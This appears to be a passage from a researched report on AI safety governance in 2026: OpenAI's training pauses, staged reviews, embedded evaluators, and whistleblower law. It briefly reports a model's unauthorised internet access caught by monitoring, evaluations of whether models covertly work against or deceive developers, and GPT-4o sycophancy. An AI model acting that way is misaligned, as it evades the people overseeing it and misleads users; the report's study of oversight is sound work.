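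OpenAI also paused work on models still in training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest model intended for release, and said it was holding back its largest planned training run. After the unauthorised internet access, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a long Japanese summary of OpenAI's new rules from 日本時事新聞, describes this second pause.

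In the September incident, monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff did not stop the work for two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to decide to give that order.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, saw the August pause as a legitimate attempt by OpenAI to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic also faced a voluntary federal review, but the government had not published its details, so outsiders could not tell whether it affected either company's releases.

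### Reviews at each stage of development

OpenAI set out its new rules in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into three stages, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next one:

1. **Research.** Staff train and test the model in isolation from the internet, with constant monitoring.
2. **Internal deployment.** Employees use it for real work, where it may have access to the internet, company messages and source code.
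3. **External deployment.** Customers can use it, and the company must also guard against people who want to do harm.

The reviews examine both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI says it may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short. The most important change is to treat internal use almost as a launch, because a model that can read company messages and change company code can do damage before any customer sees it.

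A written threshold had already triggered extra safeguards for an earlier model in the series. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. At this level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's rules, reaching that level meant the release required stronger protections, without an employee having to win an argument for them.

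eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the new controls' extra monitoring was expected to add 20 percent to the computing needed during development, and predicted longer release cycles. OpenAI has confirmed that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A company that accepts extra computing and delays is doing more than issuing a statement of principles, although it could cut them again if a competitor pulled ahead.

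OpenAI also wants to adopt safety cases, the structured arguments that operators in aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documents "should be required" before a company continues any advanced training run that rewards a model for successful behaviour. As under SUBSAFE, whoever wanted to go ahead would then have to show that it was safe to do so.

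OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are harder to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. There is also no accepted limit on the probability that a model will deceive its developers.

The company also still judges its own evidence. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The new rules also let any employee propose that the company publish an incident, and the advisory group decides if people disagree. This provision covers disclosure after a failure and does not allow the employee to hold a launch.

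Government rules only partly overlap with these internal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law, covers models released to the public. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI, which OpenAI has signed, commits companies to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. The European Commission could not enforce the underlying law until August 2026, so this commitment has had little time to affect a release.

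### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could give a warning more weight, since their jobs do not depend on the product. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, which overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds.

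Publication can still prompt calls for new regulation, as happened after a METR report in November found that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Altman promised similar access at OpenAI in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

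| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Announced plans |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, then test the monitoring | Two assessments, the second only provisionally agreed |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
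| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo then has the right to explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

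The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The public could therefore learn little more about an employee's warning than that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts them and is not on an approved list. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

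The lack of Slack access is a serious limitation, because an assessor who saw only the formal test results for the GPT-4o update would have missed employees' more specific discussion of sycophancy on Slack.

Early complaints suggest that the restrictions already matter. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale warned that it might be unable to reach a definite finding. Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, welcomed the programme because OpenAI had created it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise.

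Even complete access would not give the assessors the authority to block a launch. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before its agreement with OpenAI, that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on decisions. None of the published terms requires OpenAI to delay a model when an assessor reports a problem.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

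An employee whose warning fails inside the company may want to take it to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some who do so at companies developing the most advanced AI. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to TensorFeed, a site that tracks the AI industry. The law requires these developers to publish their safety frameworks but not to get permission before a launch.

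The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk", which is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

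These limits exclude most of the people and dangers in the better-known cases. Contractors and engineers who notice a problem outside their own job do not qualify. Impersonation, harassment and emotional dependence would rarely meet the legal definition of a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law protects a much wider group of employees, but only when they report a suspected breach of the law, and many harmful features are legal.

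EU law protects more people, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former employees. It too covers only reports of a breach of law in certain listed fields, and the EU added its AI Act to that list from August 2026. The Act makes the protection more useful, because an employee who says a company skipped a required assessment is reporting a breach, not just criticising a decision. To be protected, people must normally go to the company or a regulator before going public, unless there is an imminent danger or another special reason.

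It is too early to say whether employees use these protections to challenge launches. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual, anonymised summaries of employees' reports. The summaries should give outsiders a figure for these reports, though not a full count of internal warnings.

SB 53 may not protect employees who report to outside AI safety organisations, which are not on its list of people to whom employees may report. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, alleging that they had shared confidential information with such an organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the firings were not about raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*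 (2026).

Reports differ on how far the researchers' accusation goes. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) says they accuse the company of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI. Bot Mutiny quotes a passage of the letter about the effect on those who remain, which says that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, which makes the timing sensitive but does not establish why they were fired.

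OpenAI is entitled to protect confidential information, and calling a disclosure a safety matter does not always make it legitimate. But the letter's addressees included the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, which both help oversee releases. If staff believe they could be fired for talking to outsiders, those bodies and the embedded assessors may hear fewer warnings, whatever the real reason for the firings.

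### Tested and untested rules

The rules that have changed a launch relied on documents or tests. A regulator could ask for a missing assessment, and OpenAI could point to a failed test, without having to establish how much harm the launch would cause. Court cases have also changed products, including through Meta's 2026 settlement with the states, but long after launch.

| Rule | Effect on launches so far |
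|---|---|
| EU duty to assess platform risks | Reversed TikTok Lite's rewards scheme after launch; Commission opened a case on Grok in January 2026 |
| EU duty to assess privacy risks | Facebook Dating and Bard postponed before their EU launches |
| UK duty to assess significant changes | Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026 |
| Meta's automated reviews | No stopped launch made public |
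| OpenAI's alignment standards | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved before release |
| OpenAI's staged reviews and safety cases | Slower releases, but little time to judge the full system |
| Embedded assessors | Pilots at OpenAI unfinished; no power to block a launch |
| SB 53's whistleblower protection | First public summary of reports due in 2027 |
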